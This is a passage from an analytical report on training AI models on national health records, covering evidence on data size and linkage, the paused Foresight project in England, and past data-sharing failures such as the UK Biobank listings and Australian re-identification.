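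Curiosity was trained on almost 50% more patients than Comet, many of them children, yet its predictions of new disease in adults barely changed. They improved by between 0.2% and 1.9% for five conditions and got worse by 1.7% for asthma. The big improvement was in forecasting laboratory results, where errors fell by 18% to 46%. But Nagarathnam and colleagues had also begun recording those results in finer bands, and they cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of size. After better tuning, the new model processed 56% fewer training tokens than its predecessor, counting repeats, so better engineering may meet some of the apparent need for more data.

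To measure the effect of population size in the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on samples of different sizes. Improvements became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. Models trained on a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people did at least as well. The best survey model scored 0.76, but the survey included a higher proportion of new parents, which inflates the score. After the organisers adjusted for this, the model scored 0.63. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, which tax offices don't record.

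Researchers with smaller datasets can adapt existing language models instead of training from scratch. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a model adapted this way to life histories, which beat traditional methods across 18 tasks using data on about 65,000 people. This is not a direct comparison with life2vec, but it weakens the claim that a national register is necessary.

The size a model needs also varies with the task. Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, trained five models on data from 2.3 million patients at 32 hospitals. Predictions of new prescriptions stopped improving at 11 million weights, while predictions of disease benefited from models of 32 million or more. The best model for each task beat decision trees when both learned the task from at most 1,000 labelled examples. This is a good argument for training on a large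 body of records first, because a hospital with a new question and few cases can start from a model that has already learned patterns in medical histories.

### What linking services adds

The benefit of linking records is hard to isolate because most developers train on whatever combination of records they have. One suggestive result comes from Savcisens and colleagues, whose model life2vec predicted Danes' answers to questions about how outgoing they were. An older neural network came close, and the difference was clear on only two of the four questions. The researchers concluded that much of life2vec's versatility came from the data.

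Sivak and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by feeding the register model's predictions into the survey model, which raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. Neither the register data nor the survey data could replace the other.

Linkage may help most by recording what happened to people afterwards. Of 6,877 survey members in the contest's age range, only 1,382 had a known outcome, because so many had dropped out. The registers supplied the missing outcomes for those who consented. Epic has a similar problem with deaths. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards, but a death at home may never reach the file, so a model can learn to treat a patient who died as one who stopped needing care. Joining Denmark's register of causes of death to its hospital records largely solves this.

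### Rare diseases and small groups

Larger populations provide more cases of rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 would have about 40 patients in Delphi-2M's training data, 600 in Denmark and 17,000 in Curiosity's training data. Having too few cases prevents testing as well as training. Shmatko and colleagues could score only 906 of 1,256 diagnoses in men and 957 in women, because the others had too few cases.

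Yet developers often discard the rare events that justified collecting so much data. Aratake and colleagues dropped every diagnosis and drug code that appeared fewer than 10,000 times, to make training more stable. Curiosity applies the same threshold to medical procedures, but it has so many patients that some procedures Comet left out, such as stem cell transplants, meet it.

Whole-population records can also include enough people from groups that are rare among research volunteers. *Development and external validation of machine learning approaches for risk prediction* used nationwide Swedish and Danish registers to predict heart disease in people with schizophrenia, a study that few research cohorts could support. The models from each country performed well on the other country's data.

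Including a group in the training data does not guarantee that a model works well for it. Curiosity's training data include 24 million Black patients and nearly 1.8 million American Indians and Alaska Natives. It predicts sickle cell crises with an AUC of 0.915 in adults but between 0.820 and 0.847 in children. Nagarathnam and colleagues broke down the results by children's age and concede that their averages may hide differences between other groups. People in small groups are also easier for an attacker to identify, so they may bear more of the risk without a matching benefit.

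### What the records get wrong

Administrative records cover only people's contact with services, so they miss people who needed care and did not get it. The Swedish and Danish researchers had no blood pressure readings or smoking histories, so they relied on diagnoses and prescriptions, which probably captured only the most severe cases. They add that doctors may underdiagnose heart problems in people with schizophrenia. A model trained on such records will rate an undiagnosed patient as healthy, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error.

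UK Biobank recruited people between 40 and 70, so its data include no deaths before recruitment, and Delphi-2M, which was trained on them, learned death rates that are too low for the years before people joined. National registers avoid this bias.

Medical records also reflect doctors' decisions, whose effects a model cannot distinguish from biology. For example, doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating patients in intensive care, points out that a model trained on such records may predict lower pressure after the drug. Comet flagged many patients weeks before they were diagnosed with liver or pancreatic disease, but Waxler and colleagues could not say whether this came from early signs of illness or from tests ordered by doctors who already suspected a problem.

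Chronic conditions are recorded at visit after visit, so a model can score well by predicting conditions the patient already has. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on patient records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, that gives repeated events less weight for this reason.

Accuracy can also decline as medical practice and coding change. Danish hospital diagnoses before 1995 use an older classification, and the reporting system changed again around 2019, where Shmatko and colleagues' data stop. Delphi-2M passed a short test. After training on records up to June 2020, it showed no substantial shift when predicting diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022. Hospitals will always use a model on years after its training data end, but Epic's researchers tested Curiosity under easier conditions.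 They checked its predictions of death on visits in 2022 and 2023, while its training data, from other patients, ran to April 2025.

Prediction models usually lose more accuracy when applied to a new population than a sophisticated model gains over a simpler one. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension*, a review of earlier reviews, found that only 21 of 94 models for predicting high blood pressure had been tested on outside data. In those tests, the AUC typically fell by 0.05 to 0.10. Simpler models may also lose accuracy, but a government should not assume that an advantage measured on its own population will hold in another country.

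### What would justify the risk

None of the studies above reports a trial in which patients did better because doctors used the model. Nagarathnam and colleagues list such trials among the gaps to fill before routine clinical use. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models that simulate patients, warns that realistic simulation makes it easier to produce patient histories that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

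The relevant comparison for a government is between a model trained on everyone's records and the best model it could get while exposing fewer people. The alternative might be trained on consenting volunteers, a sample of 100,000 people, or artificial records. Shmatko and colleagues trained a copy of Delphi-2M entirely on histories that the original had generated, and it scored 0.74 against the original's 0.76, although the original was trained on real people's records. If a less intrusive option comes that close, the case for using everyone's records has to rest on the remaining difference in performance.

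That difference helps patients only if a treatment can prevent some of the events. Suppose, for illustration, that one averted a tenth of the events in the Austrian study. Treating 1,000 people from the model's riskiest group would prevent about 61 events, and treating 1,000 from its safest group about 49. Using the model to choose patients would therefore prevent at most 12 more events per 1,000 treated. Officials could compare a figure like this with the number of people whose records the training exposes.

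Convincing evidence would first have to show that a model trained on national records outperforms a well-built simple model, including in later years, in another region and among the small groups the data were meant to serve. A trial would then have to show that clinics using the predictions achieved better outcomes than clinics without them. Without waiting for a trial, a government can have developers train on 1%, 10% and all of the records inside a secure research environment and compare the results before any model weights leave. If performance does not improve when developers use more than 10% of the records, there is little reason to train on the rest.

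## What happened when England trained a model on 57 million people's records?

In May 2025 two London universities announced that they were training a model called Foresight on the records of 57 million people in England. NHS England halted the project about four weeks later, and it has not restarted.

### From two hospital trusts to the whole country

Foresight grew out of CogStack, software that King's College London and its partner hospitals developed for working with patient records. Much of a hospital record is free text, so the first version of Foresight, described in the preprint *Foresight* (2022), picked out disorders, drugs, findings and procedures in doctors' notes and turned them into codes. It then forecast the codes likely to come next. The team tested it on physical and mental health records, and five clinicians independently tried it on simulated patients. The journal version,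 *Foresight* (2024), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. That model learned from the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to *Foresight*, a set of slides by Ellershaw (2025), a researcher on the project at University College London (UCL).

Like Delphi-2M, the national version learns from coded events in date order, not from notes. It has 243 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as Delphi-2M, and also receives the calendar year, so it can distinguish a patient's 2018 from their 2020. Real World Data Science (2025) explains that feeding in whole histories lets researchers make fewer assumptions about the data and scale up more easily. The drawback is that nobody has to justify including a particular part of the history.

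Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the project used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. According to Ellershaw's slides, the team used only Llama's design and started from random weights, so everything Foresight learned came from patients' records. Training took four days on eight Nvidia chips.

Training took place in NHS England's secure data environment, on events from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says that Amazon and Databricks, which supplied the computing, could not see the data, the model or its outputs. The case study gives a total of more than 10 billion events, while Ellershaw's slides give about 8 billion. *Foresight-SDE*, an earlier poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 13 billion events from 51 million people. Different stages of data cleaning may explain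 the gaps, but the public documents do not make clear how many people's records went into the final model.

### The announcement and the pause

The universities announced the pilot on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) suggested that the model could help the NHS step in earlier by predicting hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses. Two cabinet ministers praised the pilot. According to the release, the data were available for Covid-19 research and the model was restricted to such research for now.

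On 29 May the Joint GP IT Committee emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, run the committee together. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) quotes David Wrigley of the BMA, who said that GPs had not known that data collected for Covid-19 research was training an AI model. RCGP (2025) was concerned that the data had been used beyond its scope, and the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, warned that a loss of patients' trust would also undermine the benefits of AI.

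NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer carried out a review, but it defended the project. It said that approved researchers had worked inside the secure environment, that staff would check any result before it left, and that a group representing GPs had reviewed the agreement behind the project. The doctors and NHS England were both right on this last point, because the agreement was much older than Foresight.

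### Was it Covid research?

The GP records came from GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research, a collection the NHS set up in 2020 for Covid-19 purposes only. It holds the coded GP history of every patient in England who has not opted out through their practice. The campaign group medConfidential argues in its 2025 complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, that the project broke the Covid-19 limit.

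The researchers argue that Foresight studied the pandemic's direct and indirect effects. Ellershaw's slides describe tests of the model's predictions for 1,500 diseases, over the 30 days after a Covid infection and over all of 2023. The team planned to compare the model with logistic regression, a simple method that, as used here, ignores the order of events, and to check the results by age, sex and ethnicity. A pandemic delays cancer checks and heart operations, so a study of its indirect effects does need to look at many diseases.

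The weakness of this argument is that almost any illness in England between 2020 and 2023 could count as an indirect effect of Covid. The project's own documents also describe aims beyond the pandemic. The first aim in Ellershaw's slides is to show that the NHS can train AI models at scale on national data, and Covid outcomes come second. The poster lists forecasting demand, sorting patients by risk and imitating clinical trials as applications. The NHS England case study names expanding beyond Covid-related research as a future step, which implies that the team accepted the limit but hoped it would be lifted.

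medConfidential says that the publicity barely mentioned Covid until the row began. That is too strong, at least for the coverage. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025), which came out the day after the announcement, put the restriction in its opening summary. But the headline promises were about health in general, and a reader could easily have missed the condition.

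The restriction limited which questions the team could ask the model, but not what the model learned, because the training that teaches a model about Covid admissions also teaches it about dementia and childbirth. Purpose limits were written for datasets, where an official can withhold the fields that a study doesn't need. Enforcing such a limit on a general model depends on someone controlling every later use.

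### Who had approved it?

NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, made the agreement in 2020 with a consortium of universities studying Covid and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, organised the consortium. New projects did not need a new agreement. The centre's own board decided whether to approve them, which took about a month on average.

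NHS England had other checks. Its Advisory Group for Data (AGD) advises on applications for data, and its Profession Advisory Group gives the GPs' view. The second group includes members from the BMA and the RCGP, along with NHS England's Caldicott Guardian, the official responsible for patient confidentiality. The table shows what each body had considered, according to the minutes and documents that medConfidential cites.

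| Body | What it had considered | Foresight itself, before the announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Profession Advisory Group | The consortium's agreement, in June 2020 and July 2021 | No record of it |
| Advisory Group for Data | Updates to the agreement, including one in February 2024 | No record of it |
| The Data Science Centre's board | Each new project under the agreement | Yes |
| Joint GP IT Committee | Nothing | No |

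Work on the national model began in 2023, so the GPs' representatives had last looked at the agreement about two years before anyone proposed training an AI model under it. King's College London described the centre's process as rigorous and said members of the public took part. That may be true, but the centre existed to help researchers use the data, and the GPs who supplied it had no part in the decision recorded in the minutes.

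Part of the government's defence was that the agreement was older than the AGD, as the health minister Gillian Merron pointed out in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025). This explains why the AGD had not approved the agreement originally, but it is a poor reason for not showing the group a new kind of project that began three years after the agreement.

NHS England seems to have reached a similar view. By early June 2025 it had decided to suspend Foresight and end the centre's power to approve projects, according to medConfidential's reading of the minutes. The AGD then reviewed the projects that the centre had approved but not yet started, and did not support most of them, though later versions did better. *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 medConfidential article, quotes the AGD as advising on eight of these projects that any published results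 must flow from Covid purposes and that applications should be open about any plan to create models.

The suspension affected only Foresight, but people on other projects worried about the fallout. Notes from the oversight board of OpenSAFELY, another service for analysing GP records, mention a fear in June that the dispute could spread. The board asked NHS England to make clear that OpenSAFELY had no connection with Foresight (OpenSAFELY, 2025).

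### Did "de-identified" put the data outside the law?

NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, called the data "anonymised". The British Heart Foundation's medical director called them "anonymous" in the charity's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. Under the definitions used by the regulator, the ICO, the data were pseudonymised, and under its guidance pseudonymised data are still personal data.

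medConfidential's example is a woman who has given birth three or more times. The dates of her maternity care remain in her record and are almost certainly unique in combination, so they could identify her in the way that the date of a heart attack could identify Maria.

Whether the records count as anonymous matters because data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. If these records were anonymous, patients had no right to object and NHS England had no duty to explain a new purpose to them. medConfidential says that NHS England took this position, and that its public register still described such data as anonymised under a 2012 ICO code that predates the current law. This position is hard to reconcile with NHS England's promise to the doctors' committee to confirm that the project respected the principles of the GDPR.

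The dispute over whether the records were personal data seems to be over. medConfidential wrote in 2026 that the ICO, NHS England, HDR UK and the researchers who wrote the preprint all now accept that they were. Whether the trained weights are personal data is a separate legal question. medConfidential complained that the project had no plan for showing that the model did not contain personal data. Without one, it is hard to see how Foresight could ever have left the environment.

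Both disputes also involved patients' refusals to share their data. People who had told their practice not to share their GP record were absent from the pandemic GP collection, but NHS England did not apply the national opt-out. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work, which was exempt. If Foresight was not pandemic work, the exemption did not apply, and the only remaining ground for ignoring a patient's refusal was the claim that the opt-out does not cover de-identified data. The researchers could not have respected these refusals themselves because they could not tell which patients had opted out.

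### What the regulator found

The ICO does not appear to have published its findings. Its disclosure log for September 2025 shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight from someone who requested it. The only detailed account comes from medConfidential, which briefed the ICO against the project and is openly hostile to HDR UK.

According to that account, the ICO found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. It also found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the body legally responsible for deciding how and why the data are used. HDR UK had told the ICO that it made no decisions about access.

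medConfidential disputes this, and points out that the team's later preprint tells people who want the data to contact the Data Science Centre. An email address proves little, because the centre might simply pass requests on. The written procedures of the centre's board are better evidence. They say that the board decides whether a project is approved, and NHS England's register for the same agreement did not allow the consortium to sub-license the data. It is difficult to reconcile those documents with the claim that every decision was NHS England's.

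### A preprint without results

In August 2026 the team published a preprint about the national model. Cathie Sudlow, who led the Sudlow Review, is a co-author. According to the passages that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions by the time of the pause, including one on the full training set. They had also predicted direct and indirect Covid outcomes for patients held back for testing and calculated overall scores. The preprint cannot report those scores because the researchers had not yet asked NHS England to check them for release.

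No public evidence shows whether Foresight beats logistic regression, or whether it needed 57 million people's records to do so. The preprint says the approach still needs rigorous testing in clinics, open governance and continued engagement with the public and professionals. It also describes real-time use of such models as a future goal.

medConfidential asks how the 2025 publicity could have praised the model's potential if nobody outside the team had seen a checked result. This is a fair question about the NHS England case study, which said that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". The universities' release was more careful and mostly said what the model "could" do. medConfidential also suggests that someone may have seen unchecked results, but it offers no evidence that anyone did.

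The group medConfidential also found a gap in the preprint's list of datasets. The list omits a dataset that the NHS built during the pandemic with its best estimate of each person's ethnicity, although the project emphasized representing minorities. The consortium had access to 49 linked datasets and Foresight used eight, but medConfidential says that the centre set no internal limits on which ones a project could open. If so, outsiders have to rely on the researchers' account of which data the model was trained on.

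### Where the project stands

As of December 2026 Foresight remains paused. medConfidential says that HDR UK has not submitted it to the AGD and has asked to move its processing to a research environment in Wales. The government has issued a direction opening the pandemic GP records to wider research. Its title, *GP Data for Consented Research*, suggests that it will help studies whose participants agreed to take part, such as UK Biobank, which would not include a model trained on a whole population's records without asking for consent.

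No patient's record is known to have left the secure environment, and medConfidential said in its 2025 complaint that the model was still in a locked folder there. Keeping the work there also allowed NHS England to enforce the pause by withdrawing access, which it could not have done if the researchers had held their own copy of the records or the weights.

A failure of permission and disclosure stopped Foresight. The environment controlled what could leave it, but the decision about what could be done inside relied on an agreement from the first year of the pandemic. medConfidential wrote in its complaint that the project "could have been done safely" under the agreed process. Asking the GPs' representatives in 2023 might have taken several months, and the pause has already lasted eighteen. The representatives might also have refused, but the purpose of asking was to give them that choice.

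## How have data-sharing schemes failed before anyone attacked a model?

Foresight stalled over permission while the patients' records were still inside NHS England's environment. In other schemes, approved users have leaked records, researchers have re-identified people in data that a government published, and agencies have used records for purposes they had not disclosed. Of the cases in the table, only South Korea's involved training a model. The others are still relevant because a state that supplies training data relies on the same protections: contracts, vetting and the removal of names.

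| Case | What went wrong | Was a model being trained? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, 2026 | People using colleagues' logins exported volunteers' records and offered them for sale | No |
| Australia, 2016 | Researchers re-identified doctors, then patients, in published insurance claims | No |
| South Korea, 2019–2021 | A ministry gave companies travellers' face images without disclosing it | Yes |
| Royal Free and DeepMind, 2015 | A hospital trust handed over 1.6 million patients' records to test an app | No |
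| US Medicaid, 2025 | Health officials passed patients' details to immigration enforcement | No |
| Federated Data Platform, 2026 | NHS England misdescribed who could see patients' data | No |

### Records for sale on a second-hand website

UK Biobank is a charity, but the hospital and death records of its 500,000 volunteers come from the NHS and other public bodies. The Delphi-2M model was trained on those records. The charity vets researchers, and their institutions sign a contract that forbids them to pass the data on.

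On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. The charity's Oversight Committee report, published in June, gives the fullest account of what followed (UK Biobank, 2026). Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most listings offered statistics that anyone could download for free or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer the records of individual people.

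Each research project gets its own set of codes in place of names, so the charity's analysts could match a seller's screenshot to a project. One listing offered coded health records for all 500,000 participants. The analysts traced it to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. They traced another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. In both cases, the charity had vetted the account holder but did not know about the person using the account.

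The source of the remaining listing was still unclear in June. Its screenshot showed codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset matched a different project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The charity banned Chao-Yang and a partner hospital while it investigated.

The committee admits that most of this account comes from the hospitals. It does not know what motivated the sellers or who stood to benefit. It believes nobody bought the data, and Alibaba removed the listings quickly. But a contractor working for the charity obtained real records from one of the sellers.

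The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* overstates what was on offer. The committee describes tables of coded data, and UK Biobank has never let researchers download whole genome sequences. The tables were still sensitive. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) quotes the minister as saying they could include gender, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples.

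### How the files got out

From 2012, UK Biobank sent approved researchers a copy of the data and relied on them to delete it when their projects ended. In mid-2024 it made its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system hosted in Britain, the normal place to work with the data. Engineers marked every file from UK Biobank as non-downloadable.

Researchers still had to take their results away to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had made. The sellers seem to have altered the tables and exported the altered versions, which the platform treated as research results. This broke the charity's rules, which researchers had to be trained on before they got access, but no one inspected the files before they were downloaded.

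The committee's explanation for the lack of output checks is that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank decided to buy an automated system instead and began the procurement in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light. This excuse is weakened by the fact that UK Biobank, NHS England and the government already knew about the gap. In 2025 they had agreed to keep GP records off the platform until output checks were in place, but they left the same people's coded hospital diagnoses on it.

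The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they have happened. UK Biobank also searches public places for its data, but its methods missed the listings. The independent risk expert who advised the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. An anonymous email and a few days of searching turned up three listings, so the true number of leaks could be higher. Later in April, another anonymous report accused MUMDATA, a Chinese data-analysis and training company, of using participants' records without permission. Analysts traced a screenshot in its teaching materials to a project at Soochow University.

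The committee also worried that participants' records could leak through another kind of file that researchers make, the weights of a model trained on those records. It saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt such a model to reproduce the records.

### Copies that had already left

Moving researchers onto a platform doesn't remove the data they have already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank data before the policy changed, and about 200 have exemptions that let them keep working outside the platform. Roughly 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended.

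Some of those copies have ended up on the open internet by accident. Journals commonly ask authors to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it, usually to the code-sharing site GitHub. A Guardian investigation from March 2026, summarised by The Next Web, found dozens of such exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 participants. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. It can have a file taken down, but it cannot tell who copied the file before then.

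medConfidential goes further, claiming that the detailed NHS data have all leaked and change hands for about the price of a pint. The committee found nothing so sweeping. Still, a charity that cannot confirm deletion at 700 institutions is badly placed to refute the claim.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that approving researchers beforehand is not enough, and that institutions must stay accountable for the data after they receive them. UK Biobank already had some formal rules for this. Institutions filed annual compliance reports and declared that everyone with access was registered, but the charity mostly relied on them to vouch for themselves.

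### What UK Biobank changed, and whether it has reopened

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Participants' records must no longer leave the platform, and staff will check files by hand until the automated system is in place. The charity must get researchers to delete the copies they hold, and must audit whether they have. It will review how it approves researchers and punishes breaches, and set up its own security team to look for misuse. Outside experts will examine the security of its systems, although hacking played no part in the listings.

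Two of the recommendations respond to delay. The full board heard about the listings a week after the email, and the charity was still posting letters to participants in May. Under these recommendations, the board must hear within 24 hours, and the charity must be able to write to every participant on the same day. The last two are for the board to reconsider how much risk it will accept, and for research with other data holders into how easily someone could re-identify participants.

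The lack of an output check has seriously disrupted honest researchers' work. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request, cutting off work in progress, and emailed more than 28,000 researchers. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reports that the charity first planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. It expected to reopen in early May, but by June it had decided not to reopen without an output check.

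Over the summer, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), an update from UK Biobank's chief executive, set out a phased reopening of the platform from September. Researchers would not be able to download any results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, outside experts first had to vouch for the platform's security. The public bodies that supply health records also had to be satisfied, which gives them an effective veto. Each institution also had to show that it had met its own obligations.

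Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that Collins announced on 22 October that the platform had passed its security review and was waiting for approval from the government and the data suppliers. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", so the platform seems to be reopening about eight months after it closed.

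The UK government told Parliament in April that it would soon issue guidance on controlling data from research studies. The Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) in July, but it covers genomes, which the sellers had not offered.

### When removing names was not enough

UK Biobank judged that the listings had done limited harm, partly because the records were pseudonymised. Besides names, it withholds the hospital a patient went to, rare occupations, free text from doctors' notes and any date that would reveal an exact birthday. It normally gives a person's home location only to the nearest square kilometre, and only on request.

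A Guardian reporter tested this protection with a volunteer and found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the data using only their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. UK Biobank replies that in 14 years it has not heard of anyone re-identifying a participant without the participant's cooperation. This is weak evidence, since someone who looks up a neighbour's psychiatric history has no reason to report it. The volunteer's cooperation also did little to make the search easier, because friends and colleagues often know about a major operation. The committee says that "hard evidence" on the risk is lacking, so it is difficult to see how the charity could be confident that re-identification was unlikely.

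Australia's government took a larger risk in August 2016, when its Department of Health published person-level claims data for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, on the open data website for anyone to download. The claims covered services paid for by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and prescriptions subsidised by the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme. Some went back to 1984. The department had encrypted the numbers that identify patients and doctors, shifted dates by up to two weeks and removed some rare items.

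Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, began by working out how the department had encrypted the doctors' numbers and decrypting them without the secret key. They told the department in September 2016, and it took the dataset down.

In December 2017 the same researchers showed that a few facts about someone's life could pick out a single patient's record without any code-breaking. Suppose 20,000 women in the sample were born in the same year as Maria, an invented patient, and one in ten of them has a baby in a typical year. A colleague knows the birthdays of Maria's two children. Because the department shifted the dates in the records, the colleague has to search a window of about four weeks around each birthday. About 150 of the women would have had a baby in the first window (2,000 × 28/365), and only about one of those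 would also have had a baby in the second. The colleague can then read the rest of that woman's medical and prescription history.

A unique match in a one-in-ten sample does not prove that the record is Maria's, because she may be among the nine-tenths of people the department left out. A match is much more convincing for someone whose injuries or children have been reported in newspapers. The researchers found unique records that matched public information about seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a professional footballer.

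The privacy commissioner concluded in 2018 that the department had breached the Privacy Act in handling the doctors' information. The government had introduced a bill to make it a crime to re-identify data it had published, but the bill lapsed in 2019. That was probably for the best, because such a law would mostly frighten researchers who report weaknesses, while people who quietly exploit them would be hard to catch.

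People downloaded the files from Australia's release before the department withdrew them. The release had nothing to do with AI, but anyone who kept a copy could still train a model on it.

### Travellers' faces in South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Justice photographs people who cross the country's borders. In 2019 it began a project with the science ministry to develop AI that could identify travellers at the airport and track suspicious behaviour. For this work, it gave private companies access to about 170 million facial images of Koreans and foreigners, along with details such as nationality, sex and year of birth. Travellers did not know about the project until lawmakers and journalists exposed it in October 2021.

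In April 2022, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, ruled that immigration law allowed the ministry to use biometric data for border checks and that developing the system fell within that purpose. It treated the companies as the ministry's contractors, so the ministry had not needed travellers' consent to involve them. The only breach it found was the ministry's failure to disclose the outsourcing, for which it fined the ministry 1 million won, then about $800.

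On this reasoning, a ministry that may use records to do a job may also use them to build a system that does it. This is a generous reading of purpose that would easily extend to tax or benefit records. It is most persuasive if the companies work only for the state. If a contractor keeps the trained weights and sells the technology to an airport abroad, the purpose is no longer South Korean border control, even if every photograph has stayed with the ministry.

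Replacing names with codes would not have hidden the travellers, because the model has to learn from the part of the record that identifies the person, as with Maria's diagnoses.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind needed them to test Streams, an app that warns doctors and nurses when a patient may have acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results. DeepMind was not training a model on the records, although, because the company was famous for AI, many people assumed it was.

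The trust argued that it was sharing the records for the patients' own care, for which hospitals can usually assume consent. But most of the 1.6 million people did not have kidney injuries, and testing software is not treatment. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, told the trust that it had relied on an inappropriate legal basis. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken data protection law, because patients would not have expected this use of their records and the trust had not shown that a test needed so many of them.

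The ICO did not fine the trust, but required it to sign an undertaking to put things right. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, largely because a claim for everyone could rely only on facts true of every patient, and those amounted to very little. If a state misuses a whole population's records, each person may likewise be able to prove too little harm for a court to remedy.

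Hospitals could easily repeat the Royal Free's mistake when training a model. They can describe a prediction tool as patient care because it may one day help patients, but most of the people whose records are used to train it will not be treated with it.

### Medicaid records and deportation

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. The states run it with the federal government and send the federal health department detailed records about the people enrolled. In June 2025 federal health officials passed data from several states to the Department of Homeland Security. The following month they agreed to give ICE, the agency that carries out deportations, access to the details of about 79 million people, including home addresses.

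People had given those addresses to get health care. Since 2013, ICE's published policy had been not to use information from health coverage applications to enforce immigration law. Twenty states sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, temporarily blocked the government from sharing their data with ICE. In late December he ruled that the government could share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but he kept the block on medical information.

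The records in this case carried names, so no one had to re-identify anything, and no one was training a model. The law already allowed much of the sharing. A policy had protected patients, but a new administration could change it. Promises about training data have the same weakness if they rest on policy. A government could promise to use a model only for planning hospital beds, and a later one could use the same model to find people it wanted to investigate.

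### Who could see the Federated Data Platform

The Federated Data Platform connects data that English hospitals hold in different systems, so staff can schedule operations or plan for demand. Each participating trust controls its own version, and NHS England runs a national one (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). A consortium led by the American data-analytics company Palantir supplies the platform under a contract that began in March 2024.

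In July 2026 NHS England admitted that its data protection impact assessment, the document that sets out a project's privacy risks, had misdescribed who could see patients' records. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Palantir staff can view identifiable data in part of the platform. After questions from the National Data Guardian, NHS England apologised for "an error in how it described supplier access to data". Stan's headline implies that NHS England concealed the access on purpose. The error does not prove that, but patients were misinformed either way.

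The platform helps run hospitals, and the admission concerned staff access and did not suggest any model training. But most schemes for training on state data also depend on a supplier, whose engineers may be able to see more than approved researchers can. There may be good reasons for this wider access, but the privacy watchdog said it could not verify that Palantir's access was necessary.

Two parliamentary committees want the government to let the contract end in March 2027, and the government has until the end of December 2026 to tell the consortium. Ending the contract would remove Palantir's staff from the platform, but their replacements would probably need some of the same access, and NHS England would have to describe that access accurately.

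## How can a trained model reveal the records it learned from?

A trained model's weights can retain details of particular training records, an effect researchers call memorisation. Someone with access to the model can sometimes recover those details, even though the model contains no file of the records. Most of the leaks so far began differently, when someone copied, published or passed on such a file.

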